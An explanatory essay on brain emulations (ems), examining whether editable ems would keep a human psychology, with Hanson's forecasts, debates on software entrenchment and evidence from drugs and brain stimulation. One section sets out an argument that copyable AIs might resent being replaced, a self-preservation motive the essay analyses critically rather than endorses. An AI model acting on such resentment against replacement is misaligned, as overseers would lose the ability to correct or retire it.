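# Would editable brain emulations keep a human psychology?

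## What is a brain emulation, and how does it link humans to AI?

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that reproduces how that person thinks and behaves. A good one would talk like the original person, remember their childhood and be able to do their job. Nobody has yet built one of a human. The fullest account of what ems might do to a society is *The Age of Em* (2016) by the economist Robin Hanson, which applies standard economics and social science to a world where ems do almost all the work. Hanson expected ems to arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human ability. So far the opposite has happened, as AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work and nobody has successfully emulated even an insect's brain.

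Ems remain useful as a comparison because people who think about AI want to know how a software mind would respond to copying, pausing or replacement, and the only minds anyone knows well are human. By assumption, an em has a human mind that runs as software. It can therefore serve as a bridge case, which shares some features with humans and others with AI and so allows conclusions about one to be applied to the other. This use depends on what may be called the human-mind premise, that ems keep a roughly human psychology for as long as the comparison is in use. The premise is open to doubt because an em is a computer file, and people can change files.

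### From a brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of work that building an em would take. Researchers first record neurons' activity while the animal or person is alive, using either electrodes that detect single electrical spikes or microscopes that detect fluorescent markers in active cells. They then scan the brain, which destroys it. Technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image every section with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct the tracing. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the brain down to individual synapses.

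Modellers then write equations for each cell and link the cells according to the connectome. In a simple version, a model neuron adds up its inputs until they cross a threshold, sends a spike to the neurons downstream and starts again. More detailed versions track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Modellers adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches some of the earlier recordings, then check the model against recordings they held back. They can also connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that its outputs move the body and the effects return as sensory input.

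In an interview with John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared emulating a brain to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. To write the emulator, the programmer has to understand the old computer but not the program. In a brain, the cells correspond to the old computer. Hanson claims that engineers need a model of how each type of cell processes signals, a detailed enough scan and cheap computers, but don't need a theory of how the cells together produce a memory or a decision.

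The analogy makes the job look easier than it is. Engineers designed every computer and documented what its parts do, but no such documentation exists for neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Candidates include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the rules by which synapses change. So an em might work without anyone understanding thought, but building one would require understanding a great deal about cells.

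Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but a simulation can do so by any means, while an emulation must reproduce the brain's internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail.

By that standard, nobody had emulated even a fly by late 2026. In September, Google Research announced in *A connectomics milestone* the publication of a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, and hobbyists soon had "fly brains" playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations with available code lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The map gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delay and the electrical properties of the cells. In March, the start-up Eon Systems had gone further, claiming to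 have uploaded a fly. According to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Eon's brain model passed a few commands such as "go forward" to a virtual body that already knew how to walk, and a short script of rules would have produced much the same video. Mapping of mammal brains is still limited to samples. In autumn 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. The largest human piece was the same size, or 0.00007% of a human brain, and proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Supercomputers do run human-scale simulations, but these test the hardware and don't model any actual person. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, estimates that emulating a human brain is a few decades away.

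### What an em gains as software

Once an em exists, anyone with the file and enough hardware can run a copy. The copy and the original share every memory up to the moment of copying, then diverge. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one scanned person a clan, and expects employers to train one em for a job and then copy it, perhaps a million times. Each copy would need substantial hardware. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the short web version of their report, that a human-scale model needs one to three petabytes of memory and about ten billion billion operations a second.

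An em can also change speed. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, and treats the kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, as the typical worker. A kilo-em experiences a year in just under nine hours of outside time. Saving is cheap enough, on Hanson's figures, for an em to store a copy of itself every five minutes of its own experience. If something goes wrong, its owner can restart it from the stored copy, and it won't remember anything since that copy was saved.

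Deletion also becomes ordinary. Hanson expects most ems to be spurs, copies that do one short task and then end or retire. Editing means changing part of the model itself, such as the strength of a connection or how a type of cell responds to a simulated hormone.

| | Human | Em | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change of speed | No | Yes, at a cost | Yes, at a cost |
| Saving and resetting | No | Yes | Yes |
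| Deletion | Death, with no copy left | One copy can end while others go on | One copy can end while others go on |
| Editing | Slight and indirect, by drugs, surgery or teaching | Any part of the model, in principle | Routine, by further training |
| Psychology | Human | Human, if the human-mind premise holds | A product of training, with no brain behind it |

The em matches the AI in the first five rows and the human in the last, which makes it useful as a bridge case. Comparing a person directly with an AI changes the mind and the software features together, so we can't tell which accounts for a difference in behaviour. Comparing the person with the em, and then the em with the AI, changes them one at a time.

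Take an argument about replacement:

1. People resent being replaced.
2. People who could be copied would resent being replaced. **(This step needs the human-mind premise.)**
3. AIs that can be copied would resent being replaced.

The first line is an observation about humans. The second keeps the human mind and adds the features of software, so an em (a brain emulation) that learns of its successor reacts as a person would. The two lines are connected only by the premise that an em has a person's mind.

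Even if we grant the premise, line two does not necessarily follow. Hanson predicts that ems will see the end of a spur less as a death than as a part of their lives they choose not to remember. If so, a fully human mind used to copying might not mind something that would appal a human worker.

The move to line three rests on a different assumption, that the resentment comes from something AIs share with ems. If it arises because replacement stops an agent from finishing what it set out to do, an AI with goals of its own could be in the same position. But if it arises from pride or a fear of losing one's place in a group, it belongs to the evolved human mind, and there is no reason to expect it in an AI just because the AI can be copied.

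### Three senses of staying human

The phrase "roughly human" in the premise covers several conditions. The weakest is that an em stays within the human range, with each of its traits near values found in some living people. A second is that it keeps human mechanisms, so its mind still works by the same processes of memory, emotion and learning. The third is that it keeps human motives, and still wants and cares about what people want and care about. An accurate em would meet all three when first scanned, but it could later meet some and not others.

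Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on one person's diary. It writes in the diarist's style and expresses the diarist's opinions, so a personality test based on its answers would place it well within the human range. But it has none of the mechanisms of the diarist's brain. If someone asks about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

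In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) fed the sensations of a virtual fly body into the wiring diagram of a roundworm, and trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, even though the worm's nervous system had evolved to control a body without legs. The researchers call the result biologically meaningless. Human-like behaviour would be equally weak evidence that an altered em still had a human mind.

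An em can lose a common human motive and still fall within the human range. Ems do not need sex to reproduce, and Hanson allows that they may suppress their sexuality, as in eunuchs. Such an em would no longer want something that most people want, but it would stay within the human range on that trait because some living people feel little or no sexual desire. Its memory and learning can work as before. The range test also applies to only one trait at a time. If an engineer also reduced jealousy, homesickness and the fear of death, each to the lowest level found in any living person, the em would pass the test on every trait but might, as a whole, resemble nobody who has ever lived.

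An em could also leave the range seen in humans while its human mechanisms and motives stayed intact. Hanson expects minds to grow less flexible with experience, until after a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones. After three hundred subjective years, an em might be more set in its ways than any living person, but it would have become so through ordinary human learning and might still love the same people.

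Different arguments rely on different senses of "human psychology". The replacement argument requires ems to have particular motives, and being within the human range doesn't guarantee them. Some living people would not mind being replaced at all. If a workforce consisted only of ems like these people, it would be within the human range, but line two would be false of every em in it.

### Why editing is the odd feature

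Copying, speed, saving and deletion leave the mind as it was. A copy has the same mind as its original, a kilo-em has the same thoughts sooner, and a restored em picks up where the stored version left off. These features do put ems in strange circumstances, and circumstances change people, but they do so through the experience and learning by which they have always changed people. (Owners can also shift the make-up of the whole population by choosing whom to copy, without altering any single mind.)

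Editing changes the mind directly. If an engineer found the connections behind resentment and weakened them, line two of the replacement argument would become false, but the em would be just as easy to copy, speed up and delete. Being editable is one of the ways an em resembles an AI, and editing can also remove the only feature that makes it like a human. After enough editing, an em would belong in the right-hand column of the table, whatever brain it started from.

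People who write about emulation often describe it as both editable and human in its values. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) says a successful upload is "editable", can run faster than real time and, "most importantly", is aligned, with the original person's values, memories and moral intuitions. It keeps those values only as long as whoever holds the editing tools leaves them alone. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines an emulation as a program that behaves truly as a human even over long timescales, and allows it to modify itself. The essay treats such an emulation as "in a sense" an aligned or mostly aligned artificial general intelligence, though it also lists self-modified cognition among the dangers. An emulation that modifies itself may well stop behaving as a human, but the definition assumes that it won't.

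Hanson avoids the conflict by expecting very little editing. Ems in *The Age of Em* get only a limited set of small, helpful tweaks, because brains are too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully.

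## Why do em forecasters expect the minds to stay human?

Hanson gives his reasons for expecting so little editing in pieces, in *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018) and in essays going back to 1994. Put together, they make an argument in four steps:

1. Engineers can emulate a brain without understanding how it works as a whole, so when the first ems arrive nobody will have that understanding.
2. Complex systems that evolved piece by piece resist redesign.
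3. So nobody will be able to reorganise an em usefully, and only a limited set of tweaks will be available.
4. So almost all ems will stay near the range of human variation.

In forecasting em wages, Hanson supposes a point at which 1,000 useful tweaks exist, so the set of tweaks may be limited but isn't tiny. Step four is only the claim that ems stay within the human range, which is the weakest sense of staying human. Hanson went further when he told Horgan that ems inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" evolution gave humans, and so keep mostly the human range of desires, even when those desires are no longer useful.

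Hanson's method also depends on step four. He forecasts the em world by applying today's economics, psychology and sociology, which describe humans, so he would have little to apply if em minds changed much. Hanson says he set the values in his scenario either to be the most likely ones or to be simple enough to support further analysis, and he puts the limit on redesigning ems in a chapter called "Assumptions". In a later post, *Opinion Entrenchment*, he admits that when one of the book's standard assumptions had some chance of being wrong, he gave that possibility far less space than its probability deserved. A forecaster can reasonably hold minds fixed to work out the rest of the forecast, but that simplification isn't evidence that em minds would actually stay human, which anyone using ems as a bridge case to AI needs to be true.

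### What Hanson expects to be different

Ems can stay near the human range and still differ from the average person, and Hanson expects them to differ a good deal. In how select they are, he compares them to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. These are his main forecasts, grouped by cause:

| Cause | How ems differ from people today |
|---|---|
| Employers copy the most productive people | Smarter, grittier, more extraverted, conscientious and agreeable; less neurotic; more often married, religious and up early |
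| Most ems are subjectively 50 or older | Prefer peace to excitement; stronger attachments and more trust; less lying and crime; weaker gender differences |
| Wages are close to subsistence | Values nearer to those of traditional farmers, with more weight on honour, order and work and less on sharing, leisure and variety |
| Copying is easy | Less fear that one copy will end; more fear of "mind theft", in which someone steals a copy |
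| Editing | Weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting; some brain regions larger or smaller |

Only the difference in the last row requires anyone to alter a mind directly. The others come from which people are copied and from the long, poor lives they lead as software. Apart from its circumstances, a typical em in this forecast would resemble a hard-working, devout, even-tempered person of about sixty.

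The forecast covers only the early em era, which Hanson thinks might last a year or two of outside time, or one to two thousand years as a kilo-em would experience it. He expects more change afterwards. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he predicts that the em economy will gradually find more useful ways to modify em brains, including making them larger, and that minds, jobs and social relations will slowly change to fit each other. He adds in *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* that ems themselves would look for ways to take emulations apart and modify them, and would do better at it than humans would have done without ems. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, he argues that human-like software has no overall disadvantage against the kinds of software we know, but that our descendants will probably change a lot whichever kind they come from.

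So step three is a claim about timing. Hanson doesn't rule out useful redesign, but he thinks it will come late because the understanding it requires will come late. Anyone who compares his ems with AI should therefore specify which period they mean.

### The brain as old software

Hanson supports step two mainly by comparing brains with old programs. Programmers write source code, in which the parts have names and comments explain what they do. Another program then translates this into object code, the machine instructions that the computer runs, and the comments disappear. In spaghetti code, the parts jump into one another so often that nobody can safely alter one without tracing many others. Hanson thinks the brain is like spaghetti code that we have only as object code.

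*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) already compared emulation to moving a program without understanding it. Hanson expected AI to arrive later than ems because designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks there is. He also observed that evolution built the brain largely by leaving old complex systems alone and adding new modules around them. If natural selection rarely managed to rebuild those old systems, engineers who barely understand them might not do much better.

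Old parts of a system become hard to change through what Hanson calls entrenchment. If one part sends a signal to ten others, all ten may become tuned to that signal's quirks over time. Improving the first part will then probably break several of the others, which will need repair too. For example, many early computer programs stored the year as two digits, and before 2000 their owners had to check every piece of code that read a date. In *Opinion Entrenchment*, Hanson says that genes change as environments change, but those entangled with large, valuable systems of other genes change much less. He sees the same pattern in law, where people come to rely on precedents, and in universities, whose division into disciplines once made sense and now mostly reflects inertia.

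Engineers could still change the entrenched parts of an em, though it would be expensive. Owners of those old programs paid for the repairs, and most of the programs kept running. The owner of an em could also spread the cost of one difficult change over every later copy, as Hanson expects employers to do with the cost of training. So we should expect engineers to change the most entrenched parts last, and only for a large gain.

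In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson hypothesizes that a system that adapts to one set of conditions tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this in species, single cells, product designs, software and brains, so he expects old ems to lose out to younger ones. Ageing humans are poor evidence for the hypothesis because their brain cells age too, and it's hard to tell how much of their lost flexibility comes from that. An em whose simulated cells never aged would be a much better test.

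The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected in 2015 that some of the most important software has improved with age instead of rotting. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of Linux to run Unix on one type of personal computer, and it now runs much of the internet and forms the basis of Android. The Apache web server, whose name is a pun on its many patches, is still widely used. Lemire was also programming with parts of Java that dated from 1998 or earlier, and he thought repeated updates had made them more flexible.

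Hanson replied by distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. He thinks systems like Linux grew so large because their core architecture suited a stable problem and nobody needed to change it. When a new environment calls for a different architecture, people mostly have to start from scratch.

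Hanson may be right, but examples chosen after the outcome is known can't show it. If an old system adapts well, he can conclude that its architecture suited the new task, and if it adapts badly, that the architecture was wrong. A fair test would require someone to identify the architecture first and then predict which changes will fail. The distinction between architecture and content also doesn't settle whether ems would keep a human psychology. Hanson defines content as anything in a brain that engineers can change without disturbing the rest, and nobody knows how much of a person's character that includes.

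### The exchange with Smigrodzki

In March 2016, Hanson defended the software comparison against Rafal Smigrodzki on a futurist mailing list, arguing that even 100 megabytes of tangled, undocumented code could take a very long time to figure out. Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, agreed that the midbrain and everything below it are tangled like spaghetti, with details fixed by the genes. But he believed that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is highly modular and most likely runs one fairly uniform learning process. Most of the complexity in an adult's cortex would then come from what the person had learned. He compared it to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose learning algorithm takes far less space to describe than the system it became after millions of games. Hanson answered that even if the simple parts fill most of the brain, engineers might need a long time to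 find substitutes for the rest.

Hanson and Smigrodzki returned to the subject in June, this time discussing whether engineers could make an old em young again by clearing out its accumulated clutter. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson asked Smigrodzki to imagine dozens of financial programs from decades ago, all doing similar jobs and available only as object code. Extracting a generic financial program from them would be very hard, and he thought extracting a generic brain from a set of scanned people would be hard in the same way.

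Smigrodzki thought the comparison with old software failed in several ways. Old programs vary widely in language and structure, while ems would differ only slightly from one another. Object code comes without comments, but whole scientific disciplines describe the brain. Unlike a financial program, a brain organises its own detailed structure from a small number of principles, and an engineer would need to know only those principles. As evidence that the brain is modular, he cited brain–machine interfaces, which can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb, using a few hundred electrodes and some signal processing.

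Hanson replied "You don't know" to most of this. In his view, Smigrodzki didn't know whether brains are more modular than typical software, whether a few principles would be enough without masses of other detail, or whether the brain's many parts are all written in the same "language". Hanson counted the interfaces as one piece of evidence, but the rest sounded to him like wishful thinking.

That is a fair reply to someone who claims editing would be easy. But step three of Hanson's argument depends on a brain being as tangled as an old financial program, and he doesn't know that it is, so that step remains open. He also expects ems to enlarge or reduce particular brain regions, which would be possible only if some regions can change size without ruining the others.

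Most of the disagreement is empirical. To measure modularity, researchers could alter each region of a working em in turn, keeping the sensory input the same, and record how much the activity of every other region changed. They could then compare the results with those from the same test on old software. Brain-computer interfaces are much weaker evidence. They show that software can pick up a command to move and carry it out by another route, so the command is separable from the machinery that normally executes it. They don't show that anyone could separate ambition from memory.

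Modellers could test the claim about a few principles by building an untrained cortex that follows the proposed learning process, giving it a body and senses, and watching what develops. Smigrodzki would be largely right if a human-like mind appeared, and Hanson would be if nothing worked until the modellers had added thousands of special details. But even success might not help much with editing. AlphaGo's designers knew exactly how it learned, but they could not tell from that which of its connections held any particular judgement about a position. Similarly, an engineer who knew how to grow a new mind might still not know where to find the fear of being replaced in an adult em.

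Perhaps the most important open question is how quickly people would learn once they had ems to experiment on. Later in the March thread, Smigrodzki conceded that working out genetically encoded circuits is very difficult, partly because each round of experiments on modified mice takes between six months and a couple of years. A programmer can change a line of code and see the first results in five minutes. Smigrodzki put the overall difference in time and cost at a factor of about ten thousand. For this reason, he expected AI to progress faster than neuroscience, at least until researchers could upload neuronal circuits and experiment on them in a computer.

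In a world with ems they could do just that, which weakens step one. Hanson is probably right that engineers could build the first em without understanding the brain as a whole, but they would then have a better tool for studying brains than any before it. They could save an em, change one thing, watch what happened and restore the saved copy. Many of the questions an employer would ask, such as whether an altered em stays reliable over a long career, would take longer than five minutes to answer. Even so, the ignorance that step one relies on could start to shrink soon after ems arrive.

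### Changing a character without redesigning a brain

If Hanson is right on every disputed point, the brain is tangled and entrenched and will stay poorly understood for a long time. Engineers would then be unable to rebuild an em's brain on a better plan, but they might still be able to change its character. Nearly all of Hanson's evidence is that brains are hard to redesign, which is a separate claim from their being hard to change in ways that alter character.

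In 1994, Hanson wrote about humans in a future without human-level AI. He inferred from our limited understanding of the brain that people would not be highly modified and would keep "the same sort of motivations and cognitive abilities". This makes sense for abilities, because they depend on how a great many parts fit together. But a motive can change because some part of the brain responds more strongly or weakly than before, even if the parts and their arrangement stay the same.

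People do something similar to real object code. Someone who pirates a program usually has no source code and couldn't rewrite the program. They find the instruction that checks for a valid licence, change a few bytes so that the check always passes, and leave everything else alone. The program is as tangled as before, but it now runs without a valid licence, which its makers built it not to do.

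People also differ enormously in ambition, jealousy, kindness and interest in sex, even though their brains share one basic design. An engineer who moved an em from one end of the human range to the other on one of these traits would be copying an existing difference between people and would not need a new design. Such an edit could remove an em's resentment at being replaced and still leave Hanson's step four true.

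A small change in a design can also have very large effects. Smigrodzki agreed with another member of the list that the jump from chimpanzee to human intelligence required much less than nine megabytes of genetic code, and guessed that it might have required as little as nine kilobytes. The exact figure is unreliable, and evolution took millions of years to find the change. But if either number is anywhere near right, the size of a tweak is a poor guide to how different the resulting mind will be.

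Hanson's own forecast fits this narrower reading of his argument. He thinks the brain's complexity makes ems unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely, and more likely to have weaker inclinations. He also expects the most entrenched features, including those that support social life, to last longest. Parenting shows how an em might keep a capacity but lose the motive to use it. Looking after a child takes patience, language and the ability to read a face, which an em also uses at work, so entrenchment would protect them. The wish to have a child could depend on much less. Hanson's argument therefore reasonably supports the idea that early ems would keep human mechanisms, but gives much less support to the idea that they would keep human motives.

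Robin Hanson has always allowed that motives could change. In his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First", he predicts that fast, cheap copying could make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. He doubted that engineers would rewrite what people want, but he expected those wants to change anyway as some copies displaced others.

Hanson could reply that a blind change to a tangled system usually breaks it. One of his examples in 1994 was emulations that are almost good enough but get some important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. He expects most of these to go crazy or attempt suicide. Nobody would employ them, so their altered characters would not spread. This is a good reason to think that most careless edits would be useless, but with this example Hanson also admits that one low-level error can wreck the character of an emulation that otherwise runs.

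According to this reply, ems keep their human character because owners discard the edits that fail, so the protection depends on how often edits fail. An owner who can restore a saved copy after each failure can try many edits, and needs only one altered em that still does its job well to make a million copies of it.

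## How easily can a brain be altered without being understood?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thought that useful edits would come almost at once. In *Book Review* (2016), a response to *The Age of Em*, he accepted that nobody might understand the brain well enough to design a new mind, but he doubted that this would prevent changes to existing ones. Even someone who doesn't know the languages used to write web pages can usually work out how to change a page's background colour by experimenting with the code. Alexander expected many tweaks to be equally crude, and some to simulate psychiatric drugs that are already prescribed.

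Hanson had suggested that ems might suppress their sexuality. Alexander remarked that he could already suppress his own with enough of the antidepressant Paxil. He also expected employers to give ems simulated stimulants such as Adderall. He thought these drugs were very good at keeping people on task, and that their main drawbacks were addiction and harm to health. An em has no body to harm, and its owner could apply the drug to only one part of the brain, withdraw it at will, and go back to a saved copy if the mind went wrong.

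Alexander's most extreme example was wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. This takes surgery in a living person but might take only a line of code in an em. He feared that if employers controlled this stimulation and used stimulants as well, they could have workers who never wanted to think about anything except their current task.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human behaviour is. The brain's parts and habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to throw them out. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People whose minds wander neglect the immediate task but may notice a hidden problem. Those who attend to colleagues and office politics often beat those who only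 do their tasks, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. Hanson's example was Alexander himself, who wrote long, careful essays while holding a demanding full-time job. He doubted that drugs against sex and daydreaming would make Alexander much more productive, and thought an em economy would want many copies of him largely as he was.

Hanson argues mostly that the edits wouldn't be worth making. He doesn't dispute that someone could make them, and he offers no assurances about the long term. Alexander's argument requires both that a crude change can alter what a mind wants or how hard it works, and that the altered mind then does better work. People have been making crude changes to living brains with drugs and electrodes for decades, so there is evidence on both claims.

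### Effort and ability

Doctors used stimulants long before anyone could explain how they worked. As Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) recount in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, researchers discovered in 1929 that amphetamine keeps people awake. In 1937 Charles Bradley found that it seemed to help children with behaviour problems, and proposed that it strengthened the brain regions that direct attention.

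Kay and colleagues tested that explanation almost ninety years later, using brain scans of 5,795 children aged eight to eleven. They compared which regions' activity rose and fell together in the 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning and in the rest. The differences were in networks involved in arousal and reward. The attention networks showed no significant difference, although the sample was large enough that the researchers would very probably have detected one. They found the same pattern in five healthy adults scanned on and off methylphenidate (Ritalin). The question remains open, because *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* (2025) reports that a related drug did alter a network for sustained attention. But doctors have clearly been able to change behaviour for most of a century with an explanation that was at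 best incomplete, which supports Alexander on this point.

Alexander has less support on whether the drugs improve anyone's work. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies comparing a drug with a placebo in healthy people who had slept normally. It measured each effect as the difference between the average scores on drug and placebo, divided by the spread of individual scores. On this scale, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that Alexander mentions alongside Adderall, had an overall effect of 0.12. Methylphenidate had an effect of 0.21, which would put the average person on the drug ahead of about 58% of people on placebo. Dextroamphetamine, the main ingredient of Adderall, had no detectable effect. The largest gains were for methylphenidate on recall (0.43) and sustained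 attention (0.42).

Those studies mostly used short laboratory tests, but jobs often require searching through many possible answers. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a task of that kind. Forty people aged 18 to 35 came in four times, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo without knowing which. Each time they worked on eight "knapsack" problems, which involve picking the most valuable combination of items that stays under a weight limit.

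The participants found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. But the drugs made them try harder and choose more randomly. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved about six more items in or out of the knapsack. Dextroamphetamine had a similar effect, while modafinil's was too small to distinguish from chance. On all three drugs, each move gained less value, and the final knapsacks were worth slightly less.

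The most important result for ems is that people whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, while weaker participants showed the reverse. Kay and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier experiments, where low performers gained most from stimulants and high performers gained nothing or got worse, sometimes while believing they had improved. In their own sample, children who had neither attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) nor a shortage of sleep reacted faster on a stimulant but got no better marks at school. Hanson expects employers to copy people as select as Olympic medallists and to be able to run each copy from a rested state, so stimulants seem least likely to help these workers.

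In *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*, however, healthy volunteers on modafinil did clearly better than those on placebo in the hardest stages of memory and planning tests. Alexander could also point out that all these experiments put a standard dose through the whole body, while an employer with a saved em could try a hundred doses in fifty brain regions and keep the best. This might produce the extra effort without the extra randomness, but nobody knows. If both come from the same change in the same cells, targeting couldn't separate them.

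Some important side effects are mental, so losing the body doesn't remove them. A stimulated em wouldn't get heart trouble, but it could still work long hours on a bad plan. An employer might accept that for dull, well-defined work, but the em would be less suited to designing a bridge or managing other ems.

### Moods, wants and compulsions

Drugs that alter mood can also alter character, at least in people who are unwell. *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009) describes a trial in which 120 depressed adults took paroxetine, 60 took a placebo and 60 had cognitive therapy. A depressed person who recovers will give less gloomy answers on a personality test, so the researchers compared patients whose depression had improved by the same amount. Those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable, as those on placebo,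 and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion. A later analysis, *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* (2016), likewise found that relief from other psychological symptoms couldn't fully explain the fall in neuroticism.

*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (2023) reports that depressed patients became less neurotic, less disagreeable and less impulsive after either treatment. Psilocybin is a hallucinogen and escitalopram an ordinary antidepressant, so it would be surprising if both directly changed the same three traits in the same way. Some of the change was probably just recovery from depression, which is why a comparison with placebo matters.

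An em chosen for its good temper has no depression to recover from, so trials in healthy people are a closer comparison. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) gave escitalopram or a placebo for four weeks to 80 healthy people who had a parent or sibling with a history of depression. Neuroticism didn't change significantly on either of the two questionnaires used. Agreeableness rose a little, but the rise wasn't significant after correction for the number of traits tested. The trial was short, and several people in the drug group had little of the drug in their blood. Knorr and colleagues also describe two smaller trials in healthy people without that family history. In one, with 51 participants, four weeks of paroxetine reduced negative emotion and made people more sociable. In the other, with 20, two weeks of citalopram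 made them more self-directed.

Antidepressants may shift the character of healthy people somewhat, but the evidence is thin and the effects look smaller than in patients. There is stronger evidence for Alexander's claim about sex. The healthy people on escitalopram, which belongs to the same class of drugs as Paxil, reported significantly more sexual side effects than those on placebo, at a fairly low dose. Such side effects include physical difficulties as well as loss of desire, so this result doesn't show how much the drug changed what people wanted. Still, these drugs affect sex even though nobody designed them to.

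Parkinson's disease provides striking evidence that a simple chemical change can create new wants. Patients lose the neurons that supply dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward, and many take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors. Some then develop impulse control disorders. According to *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a guideline of the German Society of Neurology, these mainly involve gambling, compulsive shopping, binge eating or a preoccupation with sex. In the largest survey, of more than 3,000 patients, 14% had at least one such disorder.

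That figure is a snapshot of people at every stage of treatment. Corvol and colleagues (2018) instead followed 411 patients for up to five years in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*. Among the 306 who had no such disorder at the start, they estimated that 51.5% of those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist would develop one within five years, against 12.4% of those who never had. The study did not assign drugs at random, and so few patients had never taken an agonist that the 12.4% could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. But the risk rose with larger doses and longer treatment, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. That pattern is hard to explain unless the drugs were responsible.

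These patients were taking the drug to move better. Their doctors changed what they wanted by accident and with no theory of gambling, which suggests that broad motives are easy to change but hard to change in a chosen direction. The same treatment made some people gamble and others eat, and about half did neither. Levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, had no strong link to the disorders in the same study, though anyone reasoning simply from "more dopamine" would have expected one. An em's owner could find out by trial what each change did, but would have to watch for a long time, because in many patients the new behaviour took years to appear.

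### Electrodes

Deep brain stimulation is closer to editing than a drug is, because it acts on a chosen spot. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, usually to treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, and a clinician then adjusts the current. If character were easy to disturb, we might expect these patients to change a lot. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* and found very little evidence that stimulation changes any lasting trait. For most traits, from extraversion to aggression, the studies found no change or had conflicting results.

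Findings on impulsiveness still conflict. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024) describes one patient who became less impulsive after surgery and a study in which impulsiveness rose. The rise may occur because the stimulated region normally holds back quick responses while a person weighs conflicting options.

This is the best evidence here that character resists interference, but it is limited. Most of the studies were small, and only one was a randomised trial. Patients also usually cut their medication after surgery, which can make them apathetic and so hide or mimic an effect of the stimulation. In addition, clinicians were trying to avoid changes of character. Wilt and colleagues mention case reports of emotional disturbances caused by stimulation, which clinicians mostly corrected quickly by adjusting the settings. Because doctors tuned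 such effects away, we can infer little from the average across their patients about what someone could do if they wanted to produce them.

Individual cases suggest that brain stimulation can change a wide range of preferences and behavior. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old patient who suddenly developed a strong liking for Johnny Cash after surgeons put electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. The liking didn't wear off with repeated listening. *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing* (Heldmann, Berding and colleagues, 2012) reports that a 38-year-old man being treated for severe alcohol addiction made more cautious choices in a gambling game with the current on than with it off. These are single patients, and the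 musical taste could have had other causes. But if the stimulation did cause it, it did so without anyone knowing where a liking for Johnny Cash is stored or how to produce one deliberately.

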